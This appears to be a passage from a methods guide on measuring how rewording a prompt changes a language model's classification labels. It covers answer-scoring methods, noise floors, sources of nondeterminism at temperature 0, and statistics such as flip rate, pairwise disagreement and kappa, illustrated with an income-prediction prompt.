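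Full instructions do not always reduce sensitivity. On AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, they gave lower accuracy than minimal prompts. Two of the models also did worse with full instructions on the other text-classification sets, sometimes with a larger spread. Most of these problems disappeared, except on AG News, when Pecher and colleagues used instruction-trained versions of the models and added two worked examples per class. They also note that other researchers have found large effects with well-specified prompts, though often from larger changes.

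Some of the minimal prompts also ask different questions, as the printed lists show. One emotion prompt ends "Reading this, one might feel", which asks about the reader's emotion, and another ends "It can be interpreted as expressing", which asks about the writer's. A story that expresses shame can make its reader angry, so a model that gives different labels for the two prompts may be right both times. Nearly all the full instructions ask for the sentence's emotion and repeat the same seven options. They are more alike in meaning and wording than the minimal prompts, so part of the reduction in spread may have little to do with how clearly they state the task.

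Çelebi and Penczynski extended the comparison to newer models, including GPT 5.4, and to much longer prompts. They had the models classify chat messages from economic experiments, using either one-line category descriptions or the full codebook. On one task, identifying how strategically a player was thinking, the codebook raised GPT 5.4's accuracy from 47% to 81%. The codebook also reduced the effect of formatting. For the small model Qwen 3.5 9B, half of the 12 format comparisons changed accuracy significantly with one-line descriptions, and none did with the full codebook. Translating the text into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for all four models when the prompt contained no worked examples.

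These results measure accuracy, which can stay the same even when many labels change. The significance test that Çelebi and Penczynski use does not detect gains and losses that cancel out. They also describe their codebooks as a best case, because the categories come from formal theories and the messages come from games with fixed rules.

They also suggest that stability under rewording is a sign of a well-specified prompt. This is a useful rough diagnostic, but it cannot replace an equivalence check. A model that answers "below" for everyone is stable however vague the prompt is. And if all instability were taken as proof of a poor prompt, it could never count against a model.

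The income prompt is fairly well specified. It gives the population, the options and the form of the reply, but it does not define income or cover an income of exactly $50,000. A developer could add, "Count the person's own income from all sources before tax, and treat exactly $50,000 as below." One sentence like this is probably worth adding, but a long list of such rules may not be. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues found that underspecified prompts were twice as likely to get worse when the model or prompt changed. They also found that spelling out every requirement did not consistently help, because requirements can conflict and models can follow only so many of them.

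### People given the same altered instructions

People also respond to wording, so it may be unreasonable to expect models to be perfectly stable. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) had human annotators and five open models rate how offensive a text was or name the emotion in it, using a base instruction and nine altered versions. Ten people labelled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. Each model gave 100 sampled answers per text and version. The researchers measured the distance between the distribution of answers under the altered instruction and the distribution under the base instruction, where zero means the two are identical.

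Both people and models answered differently when synonyms replaced the emotion labels, with a distance of 0.44 for people and between 0.35 and 0.48 for the models. Reversing the order of the labels on the offensiveness task gave a distance of 0.32 for people, close to their average for all versions, and between 0.18 and 0.48 for the models. Li and colleagues conclude that reversed labels and typing errors affect people less than models.

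The raw distances average 0.32 for humans and 0.22 for the models, but they are hard to compare directly because the human distributions are much rougher, with ten answers per text instead of 100. Two groups of ten people would differ even under identical instructions, and a second group with the base instruction would have shown by how much. The human distances barely vary between versions, which suggests that most of the 0.32 is chance, whereas the models' distances depend heavily on the edit.

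Some of the changes still affected people's answers. In significance tests against the base instruction, reversed labels shifted people's offensiveness ratings, and one set of misspelled labels changed how they labelled emotions. Asking annotators to be careful also changed people's emotion labels, but it had almost no effect on the models. Eight of the 18 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. But the tests treat answers as independent even though each person labelled 20 texts, so the weaker results are doubtful.

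A new label set or an added definition changes the task, so nobody should expect the same answers. For other rewordings, how much stability it is reasonable to demand depends on what the model replaces. Researchers who use a model instead of a pool of annotators already accept a lot of disagreement. In one of the datasets that Çelebi and Penczynski use, two annotators deciding whether a message contained a promise had an agreement of only 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A model whose answers differ less between wordings than those annotators' answers differed from each other is no worse than what it replaces.

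An employer who screens applicants with a model can run both versions of the prompt and see whether the decisions contradict each other. This is harder with human assessors, who remember the applicant, so the employer has less excuse for missing a model's contradictions. If two versions differ only in the order of the options or in a harmless typo, the flip rate should be no higher than the noise floor. Inputs very close to the boundary will often exceed that rate, so a flip at log-odds of 0.1 is not very surprising, but a flip at log-odds of 3, where the model gave its original answer a probability of 95%, needs an explanation.

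## Running the variants and reading the answers

A language model outputs either a piece of text or probabilities for the next token, and the developer's program has to turn that output into "below" or "above". A poor conversion method can record flips when the model's prediction hasn't changed, or hide real ones. Chance variation between runs also produces flips, even at temperature 0.

### Scoring the option tokens

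The method that needs the fewest calls compares the probabilities of the two options as the next token. A single call gives the log-odds, so the developer also learns how close the input is to the boundary. However, not every provider reveals the probabilities. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark built on fables, OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, but nothing comparable was available for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and two reasoning models.

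As the minimal prompts showed, token scoring returns a score even when the model is about to write something else. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that quotes a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asks how many of 100 readers would answer correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. For 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was a letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question first. The median combined probability of the five numbers was about 10⁻¹⁵. After rescaling, these tiny probabilities looked like normal forecasts, but averaged over three Qwen3 models, they predicted the reader's success no better than chance.

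Guo and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Before rescaling, the program adds up the probabilities of the options' first tokens, a sum they call the option mass. They treat a median below 0.5 as a warning. The usual repair is to start the model's reply for it, in this case with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number comes next. This raised the median option mass above 0.5 on all nine models they scored, and the Qwen3 forecasts became somewhat better than chance. For the income prompt, the reply could begin "This person's yearly income is".

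The scores can still be useful when the option mass is low. In another of their tests, the words "True" and "False" had almost no probability, yet comparing them still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. But a low mass makes flips hard to interpret. One variant of the income prompt might give the two options a mass of 0.95, while another gives them 0.02 because the model is more likely to begin with "Based on the data". Even if the scores flip between the two variants, the model might have gone on to write the same answer under both.

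A high option mass can mislead too. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which the program reads as A. If the dollar sign is a separate token, the first token also can't distinguish "$50,000 or less" from "$50,001 or more". In *Mind the Gap* (2025), accuracy differed by up to 11% depending on whether the space after "Answer:" was tokenized together with the answer letter or separately.

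### Token scoring compared with a judge

Many studies of prompt sensitivity relied on token scoring or rigid text matching. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues investigated how much of the reported sensitivity came from these methods. They tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, using greedy decoding and 12 prompt templates per benchmark. The multiple-choice templates differ in wording, layout, option labels (letters or numbers) and requested reply format.

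The conventional method for the three multiple-choice benchmarks compared the likelihoods of the options, which was possible only for the open models. In the alternative method, the model wrote a reply and a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared it with the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under token scoring ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options, to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28. With the judge, it was 0.005, and mean accuracy was 90%. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable across templates, with the average correlation between rankings (where 1 means the same order) rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

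The wording of the templates may explain why token scoring did so badly. One requires a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]" and another requires "Your choice: [option]". A model that follows these instructions begins with "I" or "Your", so the option letters probably had very little probability at the point where the program looked for them. The judge also reduced the standard deviation for the older Llama 2 7B, from 0.14 to 0.02, so newer models were not the reason for the improvement. A judge is not always necessary, since on the MATH benchmark a program that simplified the mathematical expressions before comparing them gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

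Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely a product of the scoring method, but their human study limits that conclusion. Three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. The table gives the share of questions that the model got either right under every template or wrong under every template.

| Benchmark | Model graded | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
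|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues consider 73% high. The measure is demanding, since one deviating template out of 12 makes a question count as unstable, and some deviations may be grading errors, especially on NarrativeQA, where the students agreed with each other least. Even so, on more than a quarter of the questions, and nearly half of those from GPQA Diamond, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, even though people graded the answers by reading the whole reply. The measure also misses changes from one wrong answer to another, such as from B to C. Better scoring therefore removes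 much of the apparent sensitivity, but considerable real instability remains.

A judge for the income task should record the prediction rather than grade it. It should be given the reply and the two options, and return "below", "above" or "neither". It should not be given the respondent's age and education, because it might then answer the question itself. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the judge hardly changed Hua and colleagues' results on ARC-Challenge. But *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that judges are sensitive to their own prompts, so the judge's prompt has to stay the same for all variants.

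### Replies without a usable label

A simple program can also extract the answer, but the results depend heavily on its rules. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three extraction rules to the same Qwen3-8B replies to school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 90% when the program took the last number in the reply, 88% when it required a particular marker before the number, and 55% when it searched more loosely for typical phrases and equals signs. On the income task, a program that searches for the word "above" would count "This person's income is probably not above $50,000" as a prediction of "above". If a paraphrase makes such sentences more common, the program reports flips even though the predictions are the same.

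Rewording a prompt often changes the form of the reply. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) wrote five variants of each of 150 requests and ran the originals and variants, 900 prompts in all, on five small models at temperature 0. Where the original request required a bare label or a single choice, the models often answered the variants in conversational prose. Only about 22% of these replies contained the correct label anywhere. Liu and Meng report that the other 78% or so fell entirely outside the set of permitted answers, but this leaves no room for permitted but wrong labels, so the 78% may include some ordinary mistakes. The result counts against the models only where the variant still required a bare label. The type of task predicted the failure better than the choice of model did.

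Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured the label and the format separately. Eight open models sorted 4,000 news articles into four categories and had to return the category in JSON, along with some words copied from the article. With the original prompt, 99% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies contained valid JSON. With one paraphrase, only 31% did, but when the replies were read more leniently, the category matched the one given under the original prompt for 94% of the articles. In one broken reply, the category was correct but the copied words were missing the brackets of a JSON list, so a strict parser would have discarded the whole reply.

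The safest approach is to record such replies as "no valid label", a third outcome alongside "below" and "above". The developer should also keep the raw text and note whether the model refused, hedged between the options, broke the format or ran out of tokens. For example, one variant might label all 100 respondents, while another labels 80 and returns prose for the other 20. If four of the 80 labels differ, the developer can report that 5% of the comparable labels flipped and that 20% of the second variant's labels are missing. A program that treats prose as a changed answer would report 24 flips. If it treated every reply without the word "above" as "below", the count would depend on which respondents got prose.

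*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) scores a reply as incorrect if its program finds no answer in it. This can be reasonable for measuring accuracy, but it doesn't distinguish wrong predictions from badly formatted replies. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) shows that these failures can occur separately in models given many worked examples. One model lost half its accuracy while every label remained well-formed, and two others produced up to 98% malformed replies.

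Someone should also check the extraction by hand. In *Brevity Constraints*, the extraction was correct for 98.5% of 200 randomly chosen replies. If the study compares variants, the sample should include replies from each one, because an overall error rate of 1.5% could come almost entirely from one unusual template.

### The noise floor

Even if the program reads every reply correctly, some labels will differ by chance. If a model labels an input "above" with probability 0.9, the noise floor (how often two runs of the identical prompt disagree) is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

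It is tempting to measure the noise floor on the original prompt alone and subtract it from the disagreement between variants. This can go wrong because variants may differ in how noisy they are. Let p be the probability of "above" under one variant and q the probability under another. Single runs of the two variants disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Repeated runs of the first disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and repeated runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two noise floors from the disagreement between variants leaves exactly

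(p − q)²

which is zero only if the two wordings give the same probability. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the variants disagree 42% of the time. Their noise floors are 18% and 48%, which average 33%, so the wording accounts for 9 percentage points. Subtracting only the first noise floor would give 24. If q were 1, the variants would disagree just 10% of the time, less than the first variant disagrees with itself.

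Each variant therefore needs repeated runs. Maiti and Chowdhury ran every prompt three times at temperature 0.2, but estimated the noise between runs from the original prompt only. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same label in all three runs for 97.7% of articles. If one run differs from the other two, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so the remaining 2.3% correspond to a disagreement of about 1.5% between two runs. The paraphrases changed between 4.6% and 5.9% of the labels, clearly more than the noise.

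For Llama 3 8B, however, the same calculation gives a noise floor of about 8%, while one of the paraphrases changed only 6% of the labels. That paraphrase may have been less noisy than the original, but a difference in scoring is more likely. For all eight models, the share of articles with a stable label is slightly lower than the share with valid JSON in every run, which suggests that a reply with broken JSON counted as an unstable label. The comparison between prompts parsed replies more leniently. A noise floor is only useful if it is measured with the same parsing rules used to count flips.

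Taking the majority label of several runs reduces noise, but mainly for inputs whose labels already vary little between runs. When the more likely label has a probability of 0.9, the majority labels of two sets of five runs disagree 1.7% of the time, compared with 18% for two single runs. When the probability is 0.6, they still disagree 43% of the time, compared with 48%, so inputs near the decision boundary need many more runs.

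A model that gives nearly the same answer each time a prompt is repeated may still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 select genes from a fixed table of statistics, with ten runs per prompt. Repeated runs gave nearly identical lists. Between two wordings of a request for the top 20 genes, the overlap (the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for Gemini 3. It was 1.00 for Claude, but in a separate test Claude named 20 genes per run that were not in the table, so its replies could be consistently invalid. Gemini's low overlap is weak evidence of a fault, because one wording emphasised statistical significance and the other effect size, so a different list may have been the right response.

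### Why temperature 0 still varies

Setting the temperature to 0 should remove the noise, but the setting may have no effect. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* states that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, reports that GPT-5.5 returned a normal answer instead of an error when sent a temperature of 1.5, which its model family does not support. A developer who sets the temperature to 0 may therefore still be sampling without knowing it, and the best way to find out is to repeat a few prompts.

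Where greedy decoding is available, rounding errors can still change the answer. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 4. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect the order in which it adds numbers. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which other requests are in the batch.

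*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured this effect on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The study recorded the model's most probable next token at 32,640 points in a set of texts, first running each text alone and then in batches of 32. The token changed at 62 points, or 0.19%. Running each text alone a second time changed no tokens. At all 62 points, the logits of the top two tokens differed by less than 0.05. If "above" and "below" are the top two tokens, that difference is the absolute value of the log-odds, so the answer would be at risk of changing only for inputs with scores between about 0.488 and 0.512.

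The risk depends on the number format. In a second comparison, 45 tokens changed in the 16-bit format float16 and 320 in bfloat16, another common 16-bit format that stores fewer digits. None changed in the 32-bit format, which takes about twice the memory and computation. In bfloat16, batching shifted the difference between the top two logits by as much as 0.375, enough in principle to flip the answer for an input with a score of 0.59. Text length also mattered. At 512 tokens, batching had no effect at any batch size tested, but at 384 tokens it had an effect at some. Variants of different lengths may therefore have different noise floors, even at temperature 0.

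When two next tokens are almost exactly tied, which one wins is practically arbitrary. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's internal representation of a prompt to produce such a tie. They then moved the representation by at most 10⁻⁸ in each of two directions and recorded the winning token at each point of a fine grid. The winner differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points, forming a speckled pattern with hundreds of separate patches. Because they constructed the tie, the result does not show how often real prompts come this close to one. On the income grid, this instability would affect only cells with log-odds of practically zero.

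### Reasoning on or off

*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, notes that the variation left at temperature 0 is limited to the few items on which a model's two options are nearly tied. This is fair for one-word answers, but a reasoning model first writes hundreds or thousands of tokens, any of which may be a near-tie. One changed token also changes the context for everything after it. Before applying a training method meant to reduce the problem, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had models write out solutions to mathematics problems and found that 53.8% of the solutions differed in at least one place between single and batched processing.

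Many of these differences do not affect the final answer, but some do. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same prompts through the same models in bfloat16 and float16. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, 19% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers switched between right and wrong. A provider that changes the number format between two runs could cause more flips than many paraphrases do, so all variants should run on the same software and hardware where possible.

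Reasoning also makes missing answers more likely, because developers usually limit the length of a reply. When Verma ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all of them for reasoning and never began its answer. It still scored 8.4%, presumably because the extraction program found some correct numbers in the unfinished reasoning. A paraphrase that leads to longer reasoning can seem to change the prediction when it has only pushed the answer past the limit. To prevent this, the developer can raise the limit until almost no replies reach it, and count any that still do as having no valid label.

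Turning reasoning on may move the decision boundary, so flips between variants should be counted only across runs with the same reasoning setting. When reasoning is on, the probability of the final word cannot replace repeated runs, because a model that has just written "so this person probably earns more than $50,000" will almost certainly answer "above", even if another run would reach the opposite answer.

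Running 30 variants ten times each on all 1,920 inputs would take 576,000 replies. Fewer are needed if each variant is run once on every input, then repeated only on the inputs whose labels differed and on a random sample of the rest. The random sample is necessary because some labels will have agreed by luck.

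## Measuring how often the predicted class changes

The runs produce a grid of labels with one row per input and one column per variant. Several statistics can summarize this grid in a single number, and on the same labels their results can be as far apart as 15% and 50%. The right statistic depends on what the developer wants to know, and some rise or fall with the number of variants.

### Four respondents under ten variants

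In this invented example, ten variants of the income prompt each label four respondents.

| Respondent | "Below" | "Above" | Any flip | Pairwise disagreement | Departure from majority | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, high school | 10 | 0 | no | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 31, associate's degree | 9 | 1 | yes | 20% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 34, bachelor's degree | 5 | 5 | yes | 56% | 50% | 1 |
| 50, master's degree | 0 | 10 | no | 0% | 0% | 0 |
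| All four | | | 50% | 19% | 15% | 0.37 |

If k variants label an input "above" a times and "below" b times, the formulas are

any flip = 1 if a and b are both greater than 0, otherwise 0

pairwise disagreement = 2ab / (k(k − 1))

departure from majority = min(a, b) / k

entropy = −(a/k) log₂(a/k) − (b/k) log₂(b/k)

where a term with a share of zero counts as zero. The bottom row averages each column over the respondents.

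The share of inputs with any flip is the share of people who could have had a different outcome under at least one of the phrasings. It suits an employer who wants to know how many applicants would have grounds for complaint. It counts an input whose predictions split 9–1 the same as one whose predictions split 5–5.

Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two developers, using different variants from the set of ten, would get different labels for the same person. Ten variants form 45 pairs. In the 9–1 split, the odd variant disagrees with each of the other nine, so 9 of the 45 pairs disagree (20%). In the 5–5 split, 25 pairs disagree (56%).

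Departure from the majority is the chance that a randomly chosen variant gives a different label from the majority vote of all ten. It is useful to someone who plans to use a single prompt but would trust the vote more. Entropy measures how evenly the labels are divided, from 0 when all the labels agree to 1 for an even split. A single deviating label raises it sharply, so the 9–1 split gets almost half the maximum. Entropy also extends easily to tasks with more than two classes, but a mean entropy of 0.37 is hard to explain to anyone who has to act on it.

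The number of variants affects these measures differently. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of labelling a certain person "above" on each new variant. The chance of seeing both labels is 18% with two variants, 41% with five, 65% with ten and 96% with thirty. Pairwise disagreement averages 18% regardless of the number of variants. Departure from the majority and entropy are too low on average when there are few variants. If half of all possible phrasings give a person each label, departure from the majority should be 50%, but it averages 25% with three variants and 38% with ten, because the majority label is whichever one happens to appear more often in the sample. Entropy should be 1, but it averages 0.5 with two variants and 0.92 with ten.

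*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* gave 34 models the original and five paraphrases of each multiple-choice question. On average, 15–30% of the questions received more than one answer, depending on the benchmark. The share grew with every paraphrase added. The paper takes this as a sign of increasing confusion, but the share could not have fallen, because another paraphrase can add a different answer but cannot remove one already given. The share of inputs with any flip therefore means little unless the number of variants is reported with it, and pairwise disagreement is safer for comparing studies.

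Missing labels cause a similar problem. If a respondent has only seven valid labels, the formula for pairwise disagreement still works with k = 7, but that respondent had fewer chances to show a flip than one with ten.

### Agreement beyond chance

A model that labels 95% of people "below" will agree with itself most of the time even if it picks those people at random. Two such random labellings would match on 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%, of inputs. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among several human raters, corrects for this:

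kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement, which is 1 minus the mean pairwise disagreement, is 0.81 in the example. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of the classes' overall shares. Of the 40 labels, 16 are "above" and 24 are "below", so chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and kappa is (0.81 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.61. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the value expected if the labels were unrelated to the person.

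If all ten variants had labelled the 50-year-old "below" instead of "above", every disagreement in the table would be the same, but kappa would fall to 0.26, because variants agree more often by chance when "above" labels are rare. Kappa therefore depends on who is in the sample as well as on how much rewording changes the model's labels. It can expose a model that looks stable because it gives nearly everyone the same label, but it is undefined (0/0) when everyone gets the same label. Kappas from samples with different class shares are not comparable. Because kappa is calculated from pairwise disagreement, adding variants does not systematically raise or lower it.

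### Sensitivity and consistency

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two measures for developers who need to debug a classifier. They average the model's label distribution for an input over all the rephrasings and call the result p. The sensitivity for that input is the entropy of p, divided by its largest possible value so that tasks with different numbers of classes share one scale:

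sensitivity = −Σ p(c) ln p(c) / ln C

where C is the number of classes. With two classes, this is the entropy in the table, so the example has a sensitivity of 0.37. Calculating it doesn't require knowing anyone's real income.

Consistency does require the true classes. It compares two inputs, x and x′, that belong to the same class:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p(c | x) − p(c | x′)|

Suppose the first three respondents really earn less than $50,000. Their shares of "above" are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, so the three pairs have consistencies of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.67. (The published formula also pairs each input with itself, which raises the mean to 0.78 here but makes little difference with hundreds of inputs per class.)

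The idea is that a sensitive but consistent model makes the same mistakes throughout a class, which a better prompt might fix. If the model is sensitive and inconsistent, the problem may be the model itself. Neither sensitivity nor consistency measures accuracy. As Errica and colleagues note, a classifier that always gives the same label has a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1, and one that guesses at random scores near 1 on both.

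The experiments covered four models on five classification tasks, with 30 prompts per task and temperature 0. Among cases with a sensitivity of at least 0.05, the correlation between sensitivity and consistency was −0.03, so the two measures capture different things. When Llama 3 70B sorted scientific texts into seven fields, its sensitivity was 0.04 and its consistency was 0.48. It rarely changed its label for a text when the prompt was reworded, but it gave different labels to texts from the same field.

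Consistency is a poor measure for the income task because a model can score low by using the input as it should. For example, a 24-year-old and a 50-year-old may both earn more than $50,000, but a model given only their age and education can reasonably predict different classes for them.

In a small demonstration, Errica and colleagues used sensitivity to find a gap in a prompt without using any true labels. They ranked the questions in TREC, where the task is to classify what a question asks for, by Llama 3's sensitivity. The top ten, such as "When was Hiroshima bombed?", all asked for dates. They then added a sentence to the prompt stating that questions about dates belong to the class "Number". Over the 30 rephrasings, correct labels for those ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. A person could not have guessed with confidence that dates belong to "Number" either, so the instability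 came partly from an incomplete prompt.

Other indices measure something other than label changes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, averaged the difference in correctness over all pairs of 12 prompts, which gives pairwise disagreement in correctness rather than in labels. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measured the per-token change in a response's log-probability when another variant replaces the prompt that produced it, so their index can detect an effect even if no label changes. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) introduces an index that compares how a model internally uses the same question under two templates, and applies it to 50 open models.

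### Stable accuracy with unstable labels

Suppose a prompt classifies 750 of 1,000 people correctly. A paraphrase gets 100 of those 750 wrong but gets 100 of the others right. Accuracy is 75% under both prompts, although 200 people have a different label. With two classes, every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so

change in accuracy = share gained − share lost

flip rate = share gained + share lost

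Two prompts that are each 75% accurate can disagree on anything from none of the inputs to half of them.

Faghih and colleagues measured both quantities for 13 models on two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions where the label under the original wording, which represents the prompt a developer uses, differs from the majority label over all wordings. The labels in this study are mostly grades (right, wrong or, for factual questions, not attempted). Some of the results follow.

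| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority vote | Mismatch rate | Sets with conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o | MATH-500 | 79.2% | 79.2% | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA | 28.8% | 28.8% | 17.2% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
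| Qwen3 0.6B | GSM8K | 62.7% | 60.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |

Across the study, average accuracy changed by at most 7.3 points, and usually by no more than 5, while the mismatch rate reached 23% and the share of sets in conflict reached 47%. In three rows of the table, accuracy did not change even though between 10% and 23% of the labels did.

Some conflicts are between a wrong answer and declining to answer. Qwen3 1.7B answered only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, yet 47% of its sets there were in conflict, so nearly all of those conflicts must be of this kind. Grading can also hide changes from one wrong answer to another. When Faghih and colleagues compared the numerical answers to MATH-500 instead of their correctness, the pairwise disagreement of Llama 3 8B rose from 0.11 to 0.45, because it often switched between wrong numbers. (They sometimes pair a wording with itself, which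 lowers the figure slightly.) The income task has only one wrong label, so such switches can't happen there.

The share of sets in conflict is less certain than the mismatch rate, because the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. GPT-4.1 answered 96.5% of the GSM8K questions correctly under at least one wording. The paper gives both 70.0% and 87.2% as the share the model answered correctly under every wording. The share of sets with both right and wrong answers must be the difference, either 26.5% or 9.3%, but the main results give 15.1%. The mismatch rate of 3.1% matches the detailed tables.

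Reasoning made the models more stable on average, but not in every case. Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3 8B's mismatch rate from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA but raised it from 16.3% to 20.2% on SimpleQA.

Majority voting over the paraphrases usually gave lower accuracy than the original wording. It lowered accuracy in 39 of the 52 combinations of model and benchmark, raised it in 8 and left it unchanged in 5. Voting did better when compared with the average wording, and on GSM8K it beat that average by 2 to 5 points for every model. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one and hurts when a wrong answer is, which is why several of the weaker models lost accuracy on TruthfulQA. The original wordings may also have had an advantage, since the benchmarks are public and models may have seen them in training.

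Faghih and colleagues also had models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it once. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, but mainly because they attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12% and its wrong answers from 40% to 68%.

### How many variants are enough

Twelve variants may all give a person the same label, but a thirteenth could still flip it. Let r be the share of all acceptable rewordings that would change the label given by the original prompt. If a developer draws k rewordings independently, the chance that none of them flips the label is (1 − r)^k. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

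r = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If every variant gets the same label, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of rewordings that would change it is 22% for 12 variants, 10% for 30, 6% for 50 and 1% for about 300. So even when 12 variants agree, one rewording in five could still change the label.

The formula assumes independent draws from the phrasings that matter, and few sets of variants come close to meeting this assumption. The crossed design described earlier has 30 variants but only five wordings. Even if those five were a random sample of wordings, the limit for the effect of wording would be 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. For 50 similar variants from one model, the limit is also higher than 6%, but the formula doesn't give the size of the difference. If the developer will only ever use the 30 variants, they need no such limit, because there are no other phrasings to generalise to.

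When some variants change the label, a standard confidence interval for a proportion replaces the formula. If 4 of 50 independent variants change it, the 95% interval for the share of all rewordings that would change it is about 3% to 19%.

These numbers apply to a verdict on one person. An average over many people requires far fewer variants per person. Two are enough to estimate pairwise disagreement if the developer draws a new pair for each input. With 400 inputs and a true disagreement of 8%, the 800 predictions give a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. Using the same pair for all 400 inputs would take just as many predictions but measure only how predictions differ between those two prompts.

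### Intervals clustered by input

Ten variants of each of 400 inputs produce 4,000 labels, but they are not independent, because labels for the same input tend to be stable or unstable together. Suppose the 400 inputs are 100 copies of each row in the first table. The mean departure from the majority is still 15%. Treating every label as independent gives a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85 / 4,000) and a 95% interval of ±1.1 points.

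The correct calculation first reduces each input to one number, here 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 0. The standard deviation of those numbers is 0.206. Dividing it by √400 gives a standard error of 0.0103 and an interval of ±2.0 points, almost twice as wide. Statisticians call this clustering by input. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) introduced it to language-model evaluations. The software library *evalci* (2026) implements it and cites evidence that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones.

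Kappa has no single value per input, so its 95% confidence interval is estimated with a bootstrap. The program draws 400 inputs at random from the original 400, allowing repeats and keeping all ten labels of each input together. It recalculates kappa, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

This interval reflects the choice of inputs but treats the ten variants as fixed. For the interval to cover other phrasings, the program has to resample the variants as well. With only a handful of wordings, the interval will be wide and not very reliable. Resampling variants doesn't work for the share of inputs with any flip, because a sample with repeats contains fewer distinct variants, so fewer inputs show a flip.

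If the developer runs all 1,920 inputs of the income grid, the result needs no confidence interval for input sampling. But it is an average over cells, so a 93-year-old with a doctorate counts as much as a 40-year-old who finished high school. To get the share of real people affected, the developer has to weight each cell by the number of people in it.

### Subtracting the noise floor

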